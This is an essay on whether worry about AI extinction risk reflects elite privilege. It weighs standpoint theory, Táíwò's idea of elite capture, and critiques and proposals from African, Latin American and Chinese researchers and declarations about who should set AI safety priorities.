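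Critics who speak of privilege often have in mind how exposed people are to harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, set out the complaints that people in AI ethics and AI safety make about each other, while arguing that the division into two camps is a caricature. One complaint is that elites focus on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". That applies to a dean in Beijing as much as to a company founder in San Francisco, so adding the dean to the list of concerned experts doesn't answer it.

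### What people at the margins may know

Standpoint theory gives a reason to think that exposure affects what people know as well as what they deserve. The American philosopher Sandra Harding, one of its best-known defenders, held that research which starts from the lives of marginalised people can reveal what those in charge overlook. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, a 2020 essay by Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, repeats a textbook summary of the theory in three claims: knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of it, and research programmes should reflect both facts. For example, if a credit-scoring system refuses a street trader a loan, she may discover that no office will hear her appeal, which the system's designers had no occasion to find out.

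The main objection is that disadvantage doesn't automatically bring insight, and can damage people's judgement as easily as sharpen it. Defenders reply that a social position only makes certain knowledge available, and that people have to work for it, usually together. Táíwò, who writes that "oppression is not a prep school," accepts that people can learn this way but expects suffering to harm them more often than it teaches them.

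The advantage also depends on the subject. The street trader can learn little from her experience about whether a future AI system would resist being switched off. She may have learned a good deal about whether the people in charge would switch it off, since she has seen how an institution behaves when its software fails and the people who suffer have no power. Anyone who relies on officials to act on a warning about loss of control needs that kind of knowledge too.

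### Táíwò's argument and the invited dialogues

Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, does not dispute the claims of standpoint theory, but he objects to a common way of acting on them, which is to defer to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present. His essay opens with a freelance journalist who offered to give him a story because he is Black and she is not. But he was a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they would probably never have spoken.

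Táíwò attributes this to selection. American immigration law favoured skilled workers, so about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million people in Nigeria live on less than a dollar a day. People usually get into influential rooms because of what sets them apart from those they then have to represent. Deferring to them leads to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources.

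Táíwò does not discuss AI, but his argument fits the International Dialogues on AI Safety fairly well:

1. The room has influence. Participants take their statements to senior officials and company heads.
2. The way in selects for advantage. Yao's prize, his deanship and his years at Princeton make him worth inviting, and they also distinguish him from nearly everyone else in China.
3. People who cite the list then treat him as the voice of China, or of the world outside the West.
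4. A Chinese delivery driver or a Kenyan nurse gains no say from this, and the more the list resembles the world, the less anyone asks who drew it up.

The argument can go wrong at its third step. The organisers invited Yao because he understands what mathematicians can and can't prove about an algorithm, not to speak for delivery drivers. His unusual education qualifies him for that role. Elite capture becomes a problem when someone uses his signature to show that the world's people have had their say about AI risk, but it is no objection to using the signature as technical testimony.

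There are also arguments for keeping talks small, which GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out even though it favors wider inclusion. Small groups of similar participants can agree faster, and only a few countries build the most advanced systems. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. By that measure, a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists includes nearly all the countries that make the technology but leaves out most of the countries it will affect.

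Táíwò would rather build new institutions than manage who speaks in existing ones, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water source, and within a month residents were complaining that the water was discoloured and smelled foul. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later doctored a report on lead. The official who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the people it poisoned, so a shared identity did not protect them. The residents found independent scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and proved the report false.

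Neither group could have done this alone, because the residents knew where to look and had a reason to keep looking, and the scientists could measure lead. A similar arrangement for AI, which the dialogues lack, would bring together people who test advanced models and people in the clinics and welfare offices that use them, and both groups would help choose the tests.

### Whose terms

Seth Lazar, one of the academics who criticized the extinction statement, took up the same question with Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Their paper, *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in July 2023, begins with what companies and governments were doing at the time. Big AI firms were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on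 advanced models and was planning its summit. These decisions were setting priorities, and Lazar and Nelson thought the "prevailing technical agenda" was inadequate to the most important questions.

Lazar and Nelson wanted a sociotechnical approach instead, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A technical test might check whether a model will explain how to make a toxin. A sociotechnical study would also examine who can get hold of the model, what the company earns by releasing it and whether anyone can make the company withdraw it. Lazar and Nelson claimed that only such an approach could limit "current and potential dangers", so they were not asking researchers to ignore future risks. They objected to how the field defined its problems, and including a Chinese engineer who shares the technical definition doesn't answer that objection. In its account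 of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, Stanford Ethics in Society notes that much work on AI safety omits community advocacy groups.

Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, rejects the wider definition. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he calls it a "purposeful confusion of terms" because preventing extinction is obviously different from making image generators more diverse. The two tasks do require different skills, and a company could claim progress on safety after finishing only the easier one. That is a reason to report on each harm separately, but it doesn't justify reserving the word "safety" for dangers that one group worries about. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the wide definition on the ground that people should judge efforts against every AI harm on their merits, though someone who did so might still put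 extinction first.

### African researchers

The ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, works on catastrophic risk from an African point of view. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), whose definition of "Global South" excludes China and Singapore.

Abungu and colleagues give six reasons for concern. Advanced AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make armed conflicts deadlier, help dictators stay in power, manipulate people, and deepen the dominance of Western culture. The sixth reason is the classic one, that a system with the wrong goals might cause mass death or even extinction. They add that such deaths would be "particularly unjust" in countries that had neither built the technology nor gained much from it. Extinction would also violate the duty to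 care for future generations, which they find in the traditions of many communities in the Global South. They cite only one example, from southern Africa, so their claim about many communities needs more support.

ILINA researchers have also objected to how Western companies measure catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 150 per cent of Kenya's annual output but only 6 per cent of Britain's. They propose a threshold of 5 per cent of a country's GDP. For Kenya that is about $6.5 billion, far below the companies' financial threshold. This is the voice version of the charge applied to the study of catastrophe, since whoever sets the threshold decides which countries'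 losses count as catastrophic.

Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to test models under African conditions. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, for example, so a faulty system there can do damage that a well-equipped hospital would contain. They compare current testing to the global campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same methods everywhere and failed in Africa. But when it comes to misaligned goals, they expect the continent to reveal failures that could happen anywhere, rather than failures unique to Africa. They therefore treat loss of control as a shared problem rather than a Western preoccupation.

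In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy specialist at Research ICT Africa, calls deception, biological attacks and loss of control "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. But she thinks the safety agenda misses harms that arise when institutions use ordinary systems, such as an automated welfare office that hears no appeals, or software that translates "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still cause these harms.

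Orembo wants African institutions that can produce their own evidence, ideally a regional safety institute under the African Union. She doesn't think a seat in existing forums would be enough. Her proposal is close to Táíwò's new room, and it would suit Ireri and colleagues, who also want more testing in African settings. The two sides disagree more about which dangers to stress than about what to build.

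The African literature on catastrophe is narrower than its list of titles suggests, because four of these works are not independent of one another. Abungu is also an author of *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), on how Global South countries might affect the governance of catastrophic risk, and of *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025). He studied law in Nairobi and then at Harvard before starting a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. He therefore makes the group of concerned experts more varied in nationality and profession, but hardly in class.

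### Latin America and South Asia

In March 2023 more than a hundred experts signed the Montevideo Declaration, which researchers presented at Khipu, Latin America's main AI conference. According to Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group, the signatories asked for AI that improves working conditions, respects cultural differences and strengthens the region's sovereignty. They also asked that people be able to suspend systems whose risks are unacceptable, but they did not mention extinction.

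Two Argentine signatories explain their reasons in the journalist Bruno Massare's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023). Fernando Schapachnik of the University of Buenos Aires says that the region doesn't want to be merely a consumer of AI or a source of cheap labour. Luciana Benotti of the National University of Córdoba compares sending raw data abroad and getting AI back to exporting grain and importing processed food. The researchers were stating their own priorities. Although Massare presents the declaration as a response to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, they had launched it more than a week before that letter appeared.

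Guillermo Movia, who works in Argentina for the foundation InternetBolivia.org, questions the agenda more directly. In *A hombros de ¿delirantes?*, he doubts that AI can lead only to a machine that outperforms people at most valuable work. If he is right, much of the concern about losing control rests on the industry's forecast about itself.

Others in the region work on catastrophic risk. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian who used to manage a programme at the Oxford Internet Institute, identifies Buenos Aires as the centre of this work. A group there with a couple of hundred members runs courses and publishes research on how people can supervise AI systems. Two well-known programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, have closed. Most funding for safety work comes from American philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with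 limited resources. The author accepts that this makes local institutions wary of "looking like appendages of someone else's agenda".

The same author thinks the charge that extinction talk draws attention away from present harms is not stupid, but also thinks the two concerns overlap. AI could gradually make human participation in the economy and the state unnecessary, without any sudden takeover. Latin Americans have long written about dependence on foreign technology and losing the power to decide for themselves, and this would be a more extreme case. The comparison is persuasive for gradual loss of control, but less so for the fear of a machine that kills everyone.

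Nobody can infer a regional view from these signatories. Alexandre Falcão and Sandra Avila are both at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, but Falcão signed the extinction statement and Avila signed the Montevideo Declaration. The two texts are compatible, and Stuart Russell signed both.

Evidence from South Asia is thinner, because the Indian signatories of the extinction statement gave no reasons with their signatures. Orembo reports that at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Delegates from South Africa and Costa Rica made related complaints. All three spoke for governments, which may want a bigger share of power more for themselves than for their poorest citizens.

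Critics who speak on behalf of the Global South face a similar difficulty. Abungu and colleagues cite a study in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. If those people had a real say, they might ask for faster adoption and worry less about both extinction and discrimination than the experts who argue over these risks.

### Two declarations from spring 2026

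On 13 April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies in fields such as computing and automation issued a joint initiative on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, they called for all countries to take part equally in research and governance, and opposed "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'". They probably had the United States in mind. Weeks earlier, several Chinese groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had barred some Chinese scholars, citing an American sanctions list.

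However, the dialogues that Yao helped to found are also a small circle by the societies' own standard. Equality between countries would bring in more nationalities, but even if sixteen learned societies from every country had a vote, all the voters would still be learned societies. The societies wanted to guide ordinary people towards an accurate understanding of AI and its risks, though they also asked for public dialogue. Xinhua's report mentions security as a baseline requirement, but not extinction or loss of control.

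The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela brought together, had taken a different approach two weeks earlier. Their *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) lists three urgent areas: biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic", surveillance and discrimination, and data centres that use up water in regions already short of it. It also states that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact", as Nelson had argued in Science. She was one of the sixteen signatories, along with Kate Crawford, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi.

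This is good evidence against the idea that people must choose between the two concerns. Crawford signed a warning of catastrophe, and Bengio signed one about discrimination. Each side also gave something up, since the text doesn't mention machines escaping human control. Ten of the sixteen signatories are women, and the group includes a former president of Mongolia and Kenya's technology envoy. But the signatories are former heads of government, professors and other prominent people. The declaration covers harms to poor people, who had no part in writing it.

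### Nuclear weapons, climate and the right to decide

Elites have also given warnings that the world was right to take seriously. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war might put an end to the human race. All eleven were men, and nearly all had won or would win a Nobel Prize. The first warnings about global warming also came from scientists at well-funded institutions in rich countries. The privilege of the people giving these warnings did not make either danger less real. But these examples don't show that the warning about AI is correct, because physicists could point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and climate scientists could point to temperature records.

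Poor countries may also have the most to lose. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the harm from advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa, and Ireri and colleagues show how a loss that Britain could cover by borrowing might ruin Kenya. If so, poor countries also need work to prevent a catastrophe, which weakens the priority version of the charge. But this holds only for work that would protect those countries, and safety tests that assume reliable electricity and functioning courts may not protect them.

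In both earlier cases, people who were more exposed to the danger contributed something to the debate. Fallout from American bomb tests had landed on the Marshall Islanders, who petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests a year before Russell and Einstein's manifesto. In the climate negotiations, small island states pressed for a warming limit of 1.5 degrees when larger countries were content with two. Scientists could estimate what each limit would do to the islands, but science could not settle how much damage was acceptable, and the islanders had a claim to a say in that decision that expertise could not replace.

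For this reason, the reply from breadth answers the origin version better than the voice version. The origin version is a claim about why people believe something, so a few well-informed witnesses from outside the accused group, such as Yao and Zeng, can count heavily against it. But the voice version is about who has the right to decide, and witnesses don't gain that right, or give it to anyone else, by being correct or more numerous. A safety institute that answered to African governments, and that clinics and welfare claimants could ask to investigate a system, would do more to meet the complaint than signatures from another thirty professors.
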